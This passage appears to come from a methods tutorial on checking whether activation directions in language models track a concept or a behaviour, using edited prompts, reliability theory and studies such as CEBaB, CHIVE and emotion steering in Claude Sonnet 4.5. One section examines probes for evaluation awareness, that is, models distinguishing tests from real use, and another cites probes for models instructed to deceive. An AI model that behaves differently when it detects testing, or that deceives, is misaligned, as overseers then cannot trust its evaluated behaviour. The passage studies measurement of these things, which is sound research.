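A direction can follow either the concept or the behaviour, depending on the token at which activations are recorded. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined three chat models that sometimes accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones. In these models, a few fixed tokens sit between the user's message and the reply. At the end of the user's message, the activations for harmful requests resembled one another whether or not the model refused. At the end of the fixed tokens, the activations for refused requests generally resembled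 one another, whether or not the requests were harmful.

The researcher records activations at the last position before the reply, where her "anger" direction may actually encode the decision to offer a refund. If so, any edit that affects refunds would change both the decoded value and the refund rate, even if it makes the fault more serious without making the customer angrier. She can check this with angry messages that rarely get a refund, such as complaints about a product bought years ago, and calm ones that usually do. If the decoded value is higher for the calm messages, it tracks the refund decision, or something else that leads to refunds, more closely than anger. She should also repeat the comparison at the end of the customer's message, before the fixed tokens.

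## Repeating the test with different wordings

Suppose the researcher inserts "I am absolutely furious" into 200 calm complaints about different products, and the log odds of a refund rise by 1.0 on average. She has tested many complaints but only one way of expressing anger. The model may react strongly to "furious" and barely to "I find that utterly unacceptable", and testing more complaints with the same inserted sentence would not reveal the difference.

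### Many items, one wording

The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about language experiments in 1973, in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. An experimenter might time 50 people as they read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and find that they read the nouns faster. A test that treats only the people as a sample supports conclusions only about how other people would read the same 40 words, because it treats the words as fixed. To conclude anything about nouns and verbs in general, the experimenter has to treat the words as a sample too.

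Suppose reading times vary from word to word with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. Even if nouns and verbs take equally long in general, the averages of two random sets of 20 words will differ with a standard deviation of about 16 milliseconds. Testing more participants on the same words doesn't reduce this variation. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, the usual tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

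The same calculation works for anger. Suppose the effect of anger on refunds varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log odds, and between complaints with a standard deviation of 0.8. If we leave aside the randomness of the replies and use each complaint once, the average effect has this standard error:

standard error = √(0.5² / number of wordings + 0.8² / number of complaints)

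| Complaints | Wordings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.13 |

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that rerunning a fixed prompt measures the randomness of a model's replies but not the effect of the phrasing. It recommends varying the phrasing, but warns that three versions give only an imprecise estimate of how much phrasing matters.

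### Thirty-six ways to contrast a test with ordinary use

The wording can also affect the direction itself, which matters for a dispute about whether evaluation awareness increases with model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, fitted directions in 15 models and reported that larger models separate tests from real requests better. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied 11 models and did not find this pattern. Separation went up and down as model size increased in the Qwen 2.5 family, and it declined steadily across three sizes of Gemma 2.

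Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, asked how much such results depend on the prompts that define the direction. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, then paired each of the first six with each of the second. For each of the 36 pairs, the direction is the mean difference between the activations under the two framings. The task text is identical in every framing, so any difference between two directions must come from the framings.

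Noël scored the directions on the same 400 prompts Manek used, half labelled as testing and half as deployment. The score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 across all layers. It is 0 if a direction doesn't separate the two groups at any layer and 0.5 if it separates them perfectly at some layer, even if it ranks them backwards.

The next table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, for three of the 36 combinations. All three use the same evaluation framing, which tells the model that supervisors are watching the session. The correlations are with the logarithm of model size.

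| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used only the first framing would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with size, while one who used only the third would conclude that it declines. Across all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

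A correlation over four models is fragile, though. In the last row, the entire decline occurs between the two smallest models. Noël calculates that if the trends were noise, all six evaluation framings would still produce both signs 83% of the time, so the changes of sign prove little by themselves. Splitting the 400 prompts in half gives better evidence. The 36 combinations' trends on one half correlated at 0.78 with their trends on the other, so most of the differences between framings persist with new prompts. Both halves used the same four models, so this doesn't show that a framing would give the same trend in other models, but correlations of both signs also appeared in six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models.

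The directions also depended heavily on the framings. Directions computed from the same pair of framings on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. When Noël used only the last position of each prompt, as the researcher does with her complaints, the figures were 0.98 and 0.35.

The agreement across tasks is near-perfect partly because every task appears inside the same text. Directions from separate halves of Manek's set of 203 question pairs, whose wording varies from pair to pair, agreed at 0.93.

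Noël's framings also differ in more than phrasing. One describes an agent in the middle of a job and another a person in a private chat, so we would expect the contrast with a supervised trial to mean something slightly different in each. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found a similar pattern for deception. They trained 2,000 probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B, each time contrasting an instruction to be honest with an instruction to deceive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked, while the choice of factual statements that followed explained 2.5%. But many of the instructions name different kinds of deception, such as bluffing or forgery, so the 70.6% isn't due to wording alone.

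### What more wordings buy

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much a score depends on the conditions of measurement. Suppose every student writes essays on several topics, and several teachers mark each essay. The students are the objects of measurement. The conditions that could have been different, here the teachers and topics, are called facets. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* explains that a facet is random if the researcher wants to generalise beyond the teachers or topics she used, and fixed otherwise. In these terms, Clark complained that psychologists treated words as a fixed facet when they were a random one.

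In Noël's study, the objects of measurement are the models, and the facets are the wordings (pairs of framings) and the test prompts. The reliability of a comparison between models is:

reliability = V_m / (V_m + V_mw / k + V_mi / n + V_res / (k × n))

- V_m is the variance between models that remains after averaging over wordings and prompts.
- V_mw is the variance that arises because the differences between models change with the wording.
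- V_mi is the corresponding variance for the test prompts.
- V_res is the remaining variance, including differences between models that appear only with a particular combination of wording and prompts.
- k is the number of wordings, and n is the number of blocks of test prompts. Noël divided the 400 prompts into four blocks.

A reliability of 1 means that new wordings and prompts would reproduce the differences between models exactly. A wording that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't affect the reliability, because it leaves those differences unchanged.

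Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The interaction between model and wording accounted for much more, because the models responded differently to different wordings. The smallest model had the highest score under 11 of the 36 wordings, and the largest under 14. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which uses a similar analysis for AI preferences, treats a large interaction between model and instrument as a sign that a score describes a particular pairing of the two.

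With V_m set to 1, Noël's published figures imply that V_mw is about 46, V_mi about 3.4 and V_res about 33. With one wording and four blocks of prompts, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 46 + 0.85 + 8.25), or about 0.018. The next table gives the reliability for other numbers of wordings.

| Wordings | Reliability with four blocks of prompts | Reliability with unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
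| 2 | 0.035 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 36 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | 0.541 | 1 |

Reliability therefore improves a lot with more wordings but hardly at all with more test prompts for a single wording. With four blocks of prompts, reliability stays below 0.80, a conventional standard, no matter how many wordings are used. With unlimited prompts, reaching 0.80 would take roughly 185 wordings.

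The table's estimates are slightly optimistic because they assume the wordings are independent. Noël's 36 combinations reuse the same six framings of each kind, and an analysis that accounts for this reuse gives a reliability of 0.257 for the full design.

Noël suggests that about nine wordings may be enough to compare models. This assumes that the real differences between models are as large as those in the published scores, which have a range of 0.102. After averaging over all the wordings, Noël measured a range of only 0.023. The same formula gave ten wordings for the OLMo-2 family, where the measured differences between models were larger. An analysis of Qwen2.5 that separates the two kinds of framing gave 56 evaluation framings. Ten wordings is a sensible minimum for comparing models, but not a safe general rule.

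These numbers come from a single-author preprint, and the main ones rest on four small models and a set of wordings that Noël designed. With one wording and one block of prompts, reliability was 0.012 in Qwen2.5, 0.067 in Qwen3 and 0.263 in OLMo-2. Noël also tried 12 versions of the procedure that all fitted the published descriptions but differed in details such as whether they cut long prompts short. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. At one stage, a change in the invisible characters that end each line reversed the sign of a main result.

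The formula measures how well scores distinguish between models. The researcher has only one model, so the standard error in the anger example is more relevant to her. To estimate how many wordings she needs, she can first try about ten and see how much the effect varies between them.

### A direction with the concept removed

Even a meaningless direction usually gets a score above 0, because the score is the largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. The 400 test prompts also make high scores easier to get, because those labelled as testing are multiple-choice questions and the others are users' requests, so benchmark layout again correlates with the concept. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993.

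Noël therefore built 200 control directions for each model that keep the original prompts and calculations but remove the concept. Manek's direction averages the differences between the two versions in each question pair. Each control reverses the signs of a random selection of these differences before averaging, which removes any consistent contrast between evaluation and deployment. With four pairs, for example, a control might be (d₁ − d₂ − d₃ + d₄) / 4 instead of (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄) / 4.

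Manek's code contains two ways of formatting the prompts and doesn't record which one produced the published scores, so Noël tried both.

| Model | Published score | Average control score, first format | Average control score, second format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.211 | 0.148 | 0.206 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.190 | 0.220 | 0.203 |

Across four models and two formats, the average control score was 70–116% of the published score. The published score exceeded the control by two standard deviations for one model in the first format and for two other models in the second. Scores of this size are therefore weak evidence of evaluation awareness, though these results don't rule it out.

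The researcher can make the same control from her anger pairs by randomly swapping which version of each pair counts as angry and computing directions from the swapped pairs. If an angry rewrite moves the decoded value as far along these directions as along the real one, the shift is weak evidence that the real direction tracks anger.

### Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

Noël attributes Manek's disagreement with Chaudhary and colleagues to wording. The experiment shows that wording can reverse the trend. But this probably isn't why the two studies disagree, because both took their contrasting prompts from a set of 203 pairs that Nguyen and colleagues used in their earlier study. The two studies tested different models, which may have contributed. Manek included Qwen, for example, while Chaudhary and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. Formatting may have contributed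 too, since Chaudhary and colleagues found that one model's score fell substantially when they changed the fixed text around each message.

Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen because its scores didn't rise with model size and peaked at unusual layers. They linked both patterns to reports that Qwen's training data included benchmark questions. Noël notes that such contamination should raise scores under any wording, but in Noël's data the smaller Qwen models outscored the larger ones under only half of the wordings. The training data may still be contaminated, but the unusual scores aren't good evidence of it.

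Choosing the best layer inflates every score, but the upward trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported remained after Noël subtracted an estimate of this effect. The correlation with size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. Noël could not apply the control direction because that would have required running all 15 models again. In two of the score files released with the published studies, the rows and columns appear to be swapped. The sign of the published trend depends on which arrangement is correct, and this is still unresolved.

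Manek also reported that the best layer moves earlier as models grow, from 97% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 2% in the 14-billion one. But several layers often score almost equally well. When Noël resampled the prompts, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%. The reported shift is larger than either and may be real, but the best layer varies too much for one value per model to establish it.

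The question remains open. The largest model in any of these studies has 70 billion parameters, and all the studies measured separation on the same 400 prompts. A better test would use many wordings with each model and prompts whose layout doesn't reveal the answer.

### Stable across wordings but still wrong

Suppose the researcher repeats her test with 20 angry wordings and refunds rise by about the same amount each time. Her result is reliable, meaning it recurs when she changes the wording. It is valid only if anger causes the increase. If all 20 wordings are also ruder than the calm ones, rudeness could explain every increase. Placebo edits would not reveal this, because they change neither anger nor rudeness.

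Averaging cancels errors that differ between wordings but keeps any error they share. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore lists as one assumption of this kind of analysis that all versions of a prompt measure the same thing. The analysis can't test that assumption.

Noël gives an example of reliability improving without validity. In an analysis of seven models, expressing each score relative to its control raised reliability from 0.123 to 0.484. But two of the four Qwen2.5 models scored below their controls on average. The new scores distinguished the models more consistently, but they partly measured how far a model's direction scored below a meaningless one.

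In Jayabahu's game, a model should tell allies a secret value and lie to rivals. One experiment used 15 versions of the instruction to lie. Probes fitted separately for 14 of them had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival prompts, while a single probe fitted with the remaining version scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14. The researcher should likewise keep one direction fixed while she varies the test messages, or she won't know whether the messages or the direction changed the result. A direction that is stable across wordings can still fail when the task changes.

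But in another of Jayabahu's experiments, fixed directions from the original game did badly when the model had to work out the secret value from a comparison of two numbers. In one model, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although new probes fitted to that task reached 1.000. Rewording the original game would not have revealed this weakness.

To check whether the effect comes from something that often accompanies anger, such as rudeness, the researcher can include her angry but polite messages. If ten of her 20 wordings are polite and refunds rise only with the other ten, an average over all 20 would hide the evidence that anger alone doesn't raise refunds.

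## Measuring the change in the decoded value and in the behaviour

The researcher now has enough differently worded pairs of complaints, with the two complaints in each pair differing mainly in anger. For each pair, she needs to measure the change in the decoded value and the change in how often the model offers a refund. She should decide beforehand which direction to use, where to read it and what counts as offering a refund. Otherwise she may favour choices that make the two changes agree.

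### Fixing the direction on separate data

A direction fitted to the test pairs will separate those pairs even if it encodes nothing. Suppose a researcher takes the mean difference between the angry and calm versions of 200 pairs, and the differences are pure noise, independent in each of 4,000 entries. Averaging doesn't remove all the noise, so the mean still points slightly towards each of the 200 differences. When the same pairs are projected onto it, the decoded value rises by about √(4,000 / 200) ≈ 4.5 standard deviations of the noise. On new pairs, the average rise would be zero. Real activations vary in far fewer independent ways, which makes the error smaller, but even 100 independent dimensions would produce a false rise of 0.7 standard deviations.

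She should therefore compute the direction from one set of messages and test it on another, keeping all versions of a complaint in the same set. She should also use the first set to choose the layer, because choosing the best layer on the test pairs would inflate the shift.

Activations differ in scale between layers, so raw decoded values are hard to interpret. Dividing them by their standard deviation across ordinary calm complaints gives a more useful unit.

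### Where to read the decoded value

Most language models process text from left to right, so the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. The angry kettle message is "My kettle stopped working after two days. I am absolutely furious. What can you do?", and the calm version has "mildly disappointed" instead of "absolutely furious" in the middle sentence. The researcher could read the decoded value in four places.

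| Position | What a difference between the versions could mean |
|---|---|
| "days", before the edit | Nothing, because the activations are identical in both versions |
| "furious" or "disappointed" | The two words differ in spelling and frequency as well as anger |
| The question mark, after the edit | The network has carried something forward from the edited sentence |
| A word of the model's reply | The replies differ, so the decoded value may reflect the offer of a refund |

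The question mark is the best of these. It is the same in both versions and comes before the model has written anything, so any difference in its activations must come from the earlier text. This is a good reason to edit the middle of a message and leave the ending unchanged. The network may still have carried forward the word "furious" rather than the customer's anger, but varying the wording helps with that.

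The fixed tokens between the customer's message and the reply are also shared, but activations there may already encode the decision, as they did for refusals of harmful requests. The end of the customer's message seems safer, though the decision may have begun to form there too.

Measuring at a shared position can also miss the concept. A later layer may read information about the anger directly from the position of "furious" without the network writing it to the question mark. The decoded value at the question mark would then stay the same even if the model used that information. To reduce this risk, the researcher can decide in advance to average the decoded value over every word of the final question.

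In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained copies of several text classifiers to store each concept at a chosen position. They chose the first position in BERT, which processes text in both directions, and the last in GPT-2, which processes it from left to right. The first position in GPT-2 could not have held any information about the rest of the text.

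### Scores or repeated replies

A language model assigns a probability to every next word. If the service returns these probabilities, the researcher can ask for a one-word answer, "refund" or "repair", and compare the log odds of "refund" between versions. One run gives this value without sampling noise, so she can detect very small changes. But requiring a one-word answer changes the task. In ordinary use, the replies to both versions may open with "I'm sorry to hear that" and differ only three sentences later, and the first word's probabilities wouldn't show that difference.

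She can instead send each version many times, under the company's normal settings, and count the replies that offer a refund. This measures the behaviour she cares about, but chance affects the count. If the true rate is p, the rate measured from n replies has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n). With 30 replies to each version and true rates of 20% and 45%, the difference has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. With ten replies to each, it is about 20 points.

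A single pair therefore provides little evidence, but she can reduce the noise by averaging over many pairs. For a fixed total number of replies, the average is more precise with more complaints and fewer replies to each. But complaints take effort to write and replies are easy to generate, so 30 replies per version is a reasonable compromise.

She also needs a rule for which replies to count, such as "Does the reply offer to return the customer's money?", and has to decide beforehand whether a voucher counts. Whoever applies the rule should see only the reply, since an angry message might bias their judgement.

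Ceiling effects complicate the design and interpretation of the experiment. The next table shows how much an increase of 1 in log odds changes the rate, for different starting rates.

| Refund rate for the calm version | Rate after an increase of 1 in log odds | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 95% | 98% | 3 |

A researcher who compared percentage points might conclude that anger matters for kettles and not for lamps, when the model already refunds nearly every lamp. She can leave out complaints with extreme starting rates, but she should use one batch of replies to decide which to leave out and another to measure the effect. Some complaints will have few refunds in the first batch by chance, and they will have more in the next batch even without an edit.

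Log odds put the rows of the table on the same scale, but they are infinite when none or all of the 30 replies offer a refund. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of replies with and without a refund, so 0 refunds in 30 replies gives log(0.5 / 30.5), or about −4.1. This correction is somewhat arbitrary, which is another reason to avoid extreme rates.

### Two hundred complaints in four versions

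Suppose the researcher takes 200 calm complaints and writes three edited versions of each. One makes the customer angry, one is a placebo edit, and one calmly mentions a financial loss, such as "I have already paid 60 pounds for a replacement." She collects 30 replies to each original and each edited version, or 24,000 in all. The originals get a refund 20% of the time, the angry versions 45%, and the versions with a loss 40%.

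For each complaint, she subtracts the original's decoded value and refund rate from those of the edited version. The standard error of the average change is the standard deviation of the 200 changes divided by √200. The table gives invented averages with 95% confidence intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

| Edit | Average change in decoded value | Standard deviation | Average change in refunds (points) | Standard deviation |
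|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.90 (0.82 to 0.98) | 0.60 | 25 (22 to 28) | 22 |
| Placebo | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) | 0.35 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) | 12 |
| Financial loss | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) | 0.40 | 20 (17 to 23) | 21 |

Subtracting within pairs removes the variation between complaints. If she had compared 200 calm complaints with 200 unrelated angry ones, the standard error for the decoded value would have been about 0.10 instead of 0.04. She would have needed more than five times as many complaints to match the precision of the pairs.

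The intervals for anger are too narrow if she reused her wordings. Suppose she used 20 angry sentences with ten complaints each. She should first average the ten changes for each sentence, then treat the 20 averages as her data. If those averages have a standard deviation of 9 points for refunds, the interval widens to between 21 and 29 points. With 20 values, it extends 2.09 standard errors on either side. The conclusion still holds here, but it might not have if a few sentences had produced most of the effect.

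The anger edits shift the decoded value and the behaviour together, and the placebo edits show that rewording alone doesn't explain this. Individual placebo edits still moved the decoded value by about 0.35 in either direction, so a shift of 0.5 in a single pair is only weak evidence that anger caused it.

The financial loss raised refunds by 20 points while the decoded value barely moved, so the model can decide on a refund in some way that doesn't depend on the direction. She can check whether the small shift in the decoded value is enough to explain the increase. If the anger edits worked entirely through the decoded value, each unit would add about 28 points. The largest shift the interval allows for the loss edits, 0.09, would then add only about 2.5 of the 20 points.

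If the decoded value tracked the decision to offer a refund, or the strength of the customer's case, the loss messages should have raised it too. They didn't, so the direction responds to something in the angry messages that the loss messages lack.

The table doesn't show that the direction is irrelevant to refunds. The model may use the direction for anger and other activations for money. The table also doesn't separate anger from rudeness, and she needs the angry but polite messages to do that.

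### Whether larger shifts go together

The averages leave out which complaints changed most. To use this information, the researcher can plot the 200 anger edits and fit a straight line. Suppose she gets:

change in refunds = 11.5 + 15 × change in decoded value

The slope has a 95% interval of about 10 to 20 points, so edits that moved the decoded value further also tended to raise refunds more. We would expect this pattern if the decoded value affected refunds. We would also expect it if the decoded value reflected the anger in the text but had no effect on refunds, because some of the sentences are angrier than others and would raise both more.

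The constant, with an interval of about 6 to 17, is more informative. It estimates how much an anger edit would raise refunds if it left the decoded value unchanged. If the whole effect passed through the decoded value and the relationship were linear, the constant should be about zero. The interval lies above zero, which suggests that at least part of the effect does not pass through the decoded value.

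Two other explanations are possible. The relationship may be curved, with refunds rising steeply at first and then levelling off. Or the direction may be slightly wrong, so that the decoded value only roughly measures the quantity the model uses, which usually flattens the slope and raises the constant. She can check the first by looking at the edits with the smallest shifts, but the second is hard to rule out without intervening on the activations.

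The correlation for this line is about 0.41, which understates the relationship because each version has only 30 replies. Chance could account for about a quarter of the variance in the refund changes, in which case even a perfect relationship would show a correlation of only about 0.85.

### Edited restaurant reviews

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), the best-known attempt to measure behavioural effects with human edits, studies classifiers that predict a restaurant's star rating from a review. The researchers started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. They paid people to edit what a review said about one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise), making it positive, making it negative or removing any opinion about it, while keeping everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals.

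Five people then labelled every aspect of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value.

The effect of an edit on a classifier is the classifier's output for the edited review minus its output for the original. A five-star classifier outputs five probabilities, so the effect is a list of five changes that add up to zero. Abraham and colleagues call this the individual causal concept effect. Averaging it over many pairs of original and edited reviews gives the concept's overall effect.

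People rated the same texts, so we can compare how edits changed their ratings with how they changed a classifier's predictions. Changing the description of the food from negative to positive raised human ratings by 1.84 stars on average and the predictions of a fine-tuned BERT by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42, so the classifier seems to have given service more weight than people did.

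Even with this agreement on aspects, an edit can change more than the intended aspect. One pair, meant to differ in ambiance, consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The majority labelled the ambiance negative in the first and unknown in the second, as intended, but the edit also reversed the customer's opinion of the whole visit, and the rating went from one star to five. In 176 cases, two people edited the same review with the same goal, and most of the time the ratings of their two versions were within one star of each other. The noise is therefore modest on average, although a single pair can be very misleading.

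Abraham and colleagues used these effects to check methods that try to predict them without seeing the edited text. Several rely on concept directions.

- TCAV takes the weights of a linear probe as the concept direction and calculates how fast each output changes as the activation moves along it.
- ConceptSHAP divides a prediction among several concept directions.
- INLP repeatedly fits linear classifiers for the concept and removes the directions they find from the activations, then compares the outputs before and after.

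The baseline was much simpler. To predict how the classifier's output would change if the food were bad, it used another customer's review with bad food and the same labels for service, ambiance and noise, and subtracted the output for the original review from the output for that one.

The table gives the average errors for BERT, where 0 is perfect. The first column compares which star ratings gain or lose probability and ignores the size of the effect. The second compares only the size.

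| Method | Error in the pattern | Error in the size |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matching review | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Only INLP did as well as the baseline, and only on the pattern, where its error with GPT-2 was also 1.00. The comparison is a little unfair to TCAV and ConceptSHAP, which had no information about whether an edit improved an aspect or made it worse, and so could hardly predict which ratings would rise. INLP lacked this information too. Still, a direction that detects a concept evidently does not necessarily show how much the concept affects the output. The matching baseline is also encouraging for a researcher who has only a log of customers' messages, because it needs no edits and no access to the weights.

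### From human edits to generated ones

Wu and colleagues later used CEBaB's pairs to train a second network to imitate a classifier's outputs on both the original and the edited reviews, so that it could predict the effect of an edit on a new review. With BERT, the lowest error of any earlier method had been 0.74, on a measure that combines pattern and size. Their network had an error of 0.63 when trained on matching reviews and 0.45 when trained on human edits. The human edits evidently contain information that matching reviews lack.

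In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the edited reviews instead. Using these edits predicted the effects in CEBaB well, and averaging over several edits or several matches improved every method the paper tested.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, doubt that such results provide much evidence about causal effects. People and language models both do the task by changing as few words as possible. A method that copies human editing will therefore score well against human edits, even if those edits don't show what the text would have been like if the concept had been different.

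Toker and colleagues instead generate the texts from an explicit causal model. In one of their three data sets, which is about job applications, equations with random noise determine each applicant's gender, education, work experience and other attributes. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from those values, an outline and a few facts about an invented applicant. To change one attribute, they keep the noise, outline and facts the same, recompute the attributes that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the statement again. They set GPT-4o to choose words deterministically, because otherwise the second statement might tell a completely different story.

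With these texts as the standard, the ranking reversed. The best matching method, which compared texts using the activations of a network fine-tuned for the same task, put the effects of two changes in the right order 74% of the time. Edits written by a language model were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. Toker and colleagues tried linear erasure, a relative of INLP, only on a data set about symptoms, where it scored 46%.

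But the new standard measures a total effect, because an applicant's work experience may change along with their education. The researcher wants the direct effect of anger, and a small edit is better suited to measuring that. The criticism still applies to her interpretation, because a human edit measures the effect of whatever the editor changed, and another angry customer might have written a quite different message.

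### Thirty replies per edit

CEBaB's classifiers return probabilities for five ratings, but testing a language model's free-form replies requires repeated sampling. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) does this on a large scale. Its system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model and tests explanations of that behaviour by editing the prompt.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain some code that contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including the first argument, then adds the second. With the arguments 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model usually said 2 to 9. Perhaps the names "max" and "min" had misled it. Renaming them "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, reduced the error from 26 of 30 replies to 1 of 30, a drop of 83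 percentage points with a standard error of about 7. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", brought the error back.

CHIVE works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times.
2. A second language model reads the replies, picks out unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single reply.
3. An agent, a language model that can run its own experiments, tries 5 to 15 edits of the prompt and collects 30 new replies for each. Another model applies the question to every reply.
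4. A judge, also a language model, rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

The question stays the same throughout, so the agent can't redefine the behaviour after seeing what an edit did. The anger test also needs a definition of the behaviour that stays fixed across edits.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits, not the agent's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by 15 or less. They discard edits that fall in between.

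These limits suit samples of 30. If an edit has no effect and the true rate is 50%, the difference between two batches has a standard deviation of about 13 points. Chance alone would push the difference past 15 points about a quarter of the time, but nearly all of those cases would fall in the discarded range, since a false change of 50 points would be extremely rare. However, CHIVE misses moderate effects, such as the 25-point rise in refunds, which the researcher could establish only by averaging over many complaints. There is also a floor effect, because an edit that eliminates a behaviour found in 30% of replies can't lower its rate by 50 points.

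Karvonen and colleagues also remove edits that changed several things at once, and edits whose effect disappeared when an agent made the same change in its own words. They give the example of a story whose main character changes from "Sarah" to "Anna" after trivial rewording. Such an effect is real, but it doesn't reveal a cause that a reader could name. Each of the two checks removed roughly a tenth of the cases.

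They then tested whether reading activations helps to predict what an edit will do. A language model was given the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions could also use one of three tools that describe the activations in words. None of the tools helped. Across a range of settings for Gemma, the tools changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every interval included zero. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change, but one tool's output included a statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the effective edits.

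Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive, and that researchers should ideally check them with an experiment. They add that most of the behaviours they studied were fairly simple, and more sophisticated ones might have clearer internal representations. In the anger test, the tools read activations only from the original conversation, because an edited one would have revealed the answer, so they could not show how any decoded value changed after the edit.

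## How the results compare with interventions on activations

A researcher with full access to a network can measure how the decoded value and the behaviour vary across inputs, then push the activations along the same direction and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. If the two tests usually agree, someone with read-only access has some reason to treat a joint shift in the decoded value and the behaviour as evidence that the direction affects the behaviour. The researcher can also use any disagreements to identify which joint shifts to doubt.

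### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The AI company Anthropic found close agreement in its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "blissful", "hostile" and "desperate". To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main components along which activations vary in emotionally neutral conversations, because these sometimes changed the decoded values for reasons unrelated to emotion.

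One of their tests uses near-minimal pairs. A user writes "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and only the dose changes. In another version, a user who feels great after taking the painkiller asks for help getting more. When the dose rose from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg, a life-threatening dose, the decoded value for "terrified" rose in the later layers, with the largest increase just before the reply. The message sounds cheerful at either dose, so frightened wording can't explain the rise. The larger number itself might explain it, and a good placebo edit to test this would change 1,000 to 8,000 steps in a message about walking.

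This is only half of an input-edit test, because Sofroniew and colleagues report the decoded values but not how the replies changed with the dose. Where the values are read also matters. In a separate experiment with eight prompts, emotion values just before the reply correlated at 0.87 with the values during the reply, compared with 0.59 for values at the end of the user's message. The "terrified" value may therefore partly encode the worried answer the model is about to write.

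They did measure behaviour in an experiment on preferences. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings", and asked the model to choose between the activities in every pair, presented in both orders. From the 4,032 choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, a chess rating that rises with every win. In separate prompts, they asked how the model would feel about each activity and recorded the decoded values at the words describing it.

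Activities with a higher "blissful" value tended to have higher Elo scores, with a correlation of 0.71. For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74. Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model by adding an emotion direction at the words of only half the activities. The "blissful" direction raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its contests against a rival would win about 77% of them after a gain of 212 points and about 15% after a loss of 303.

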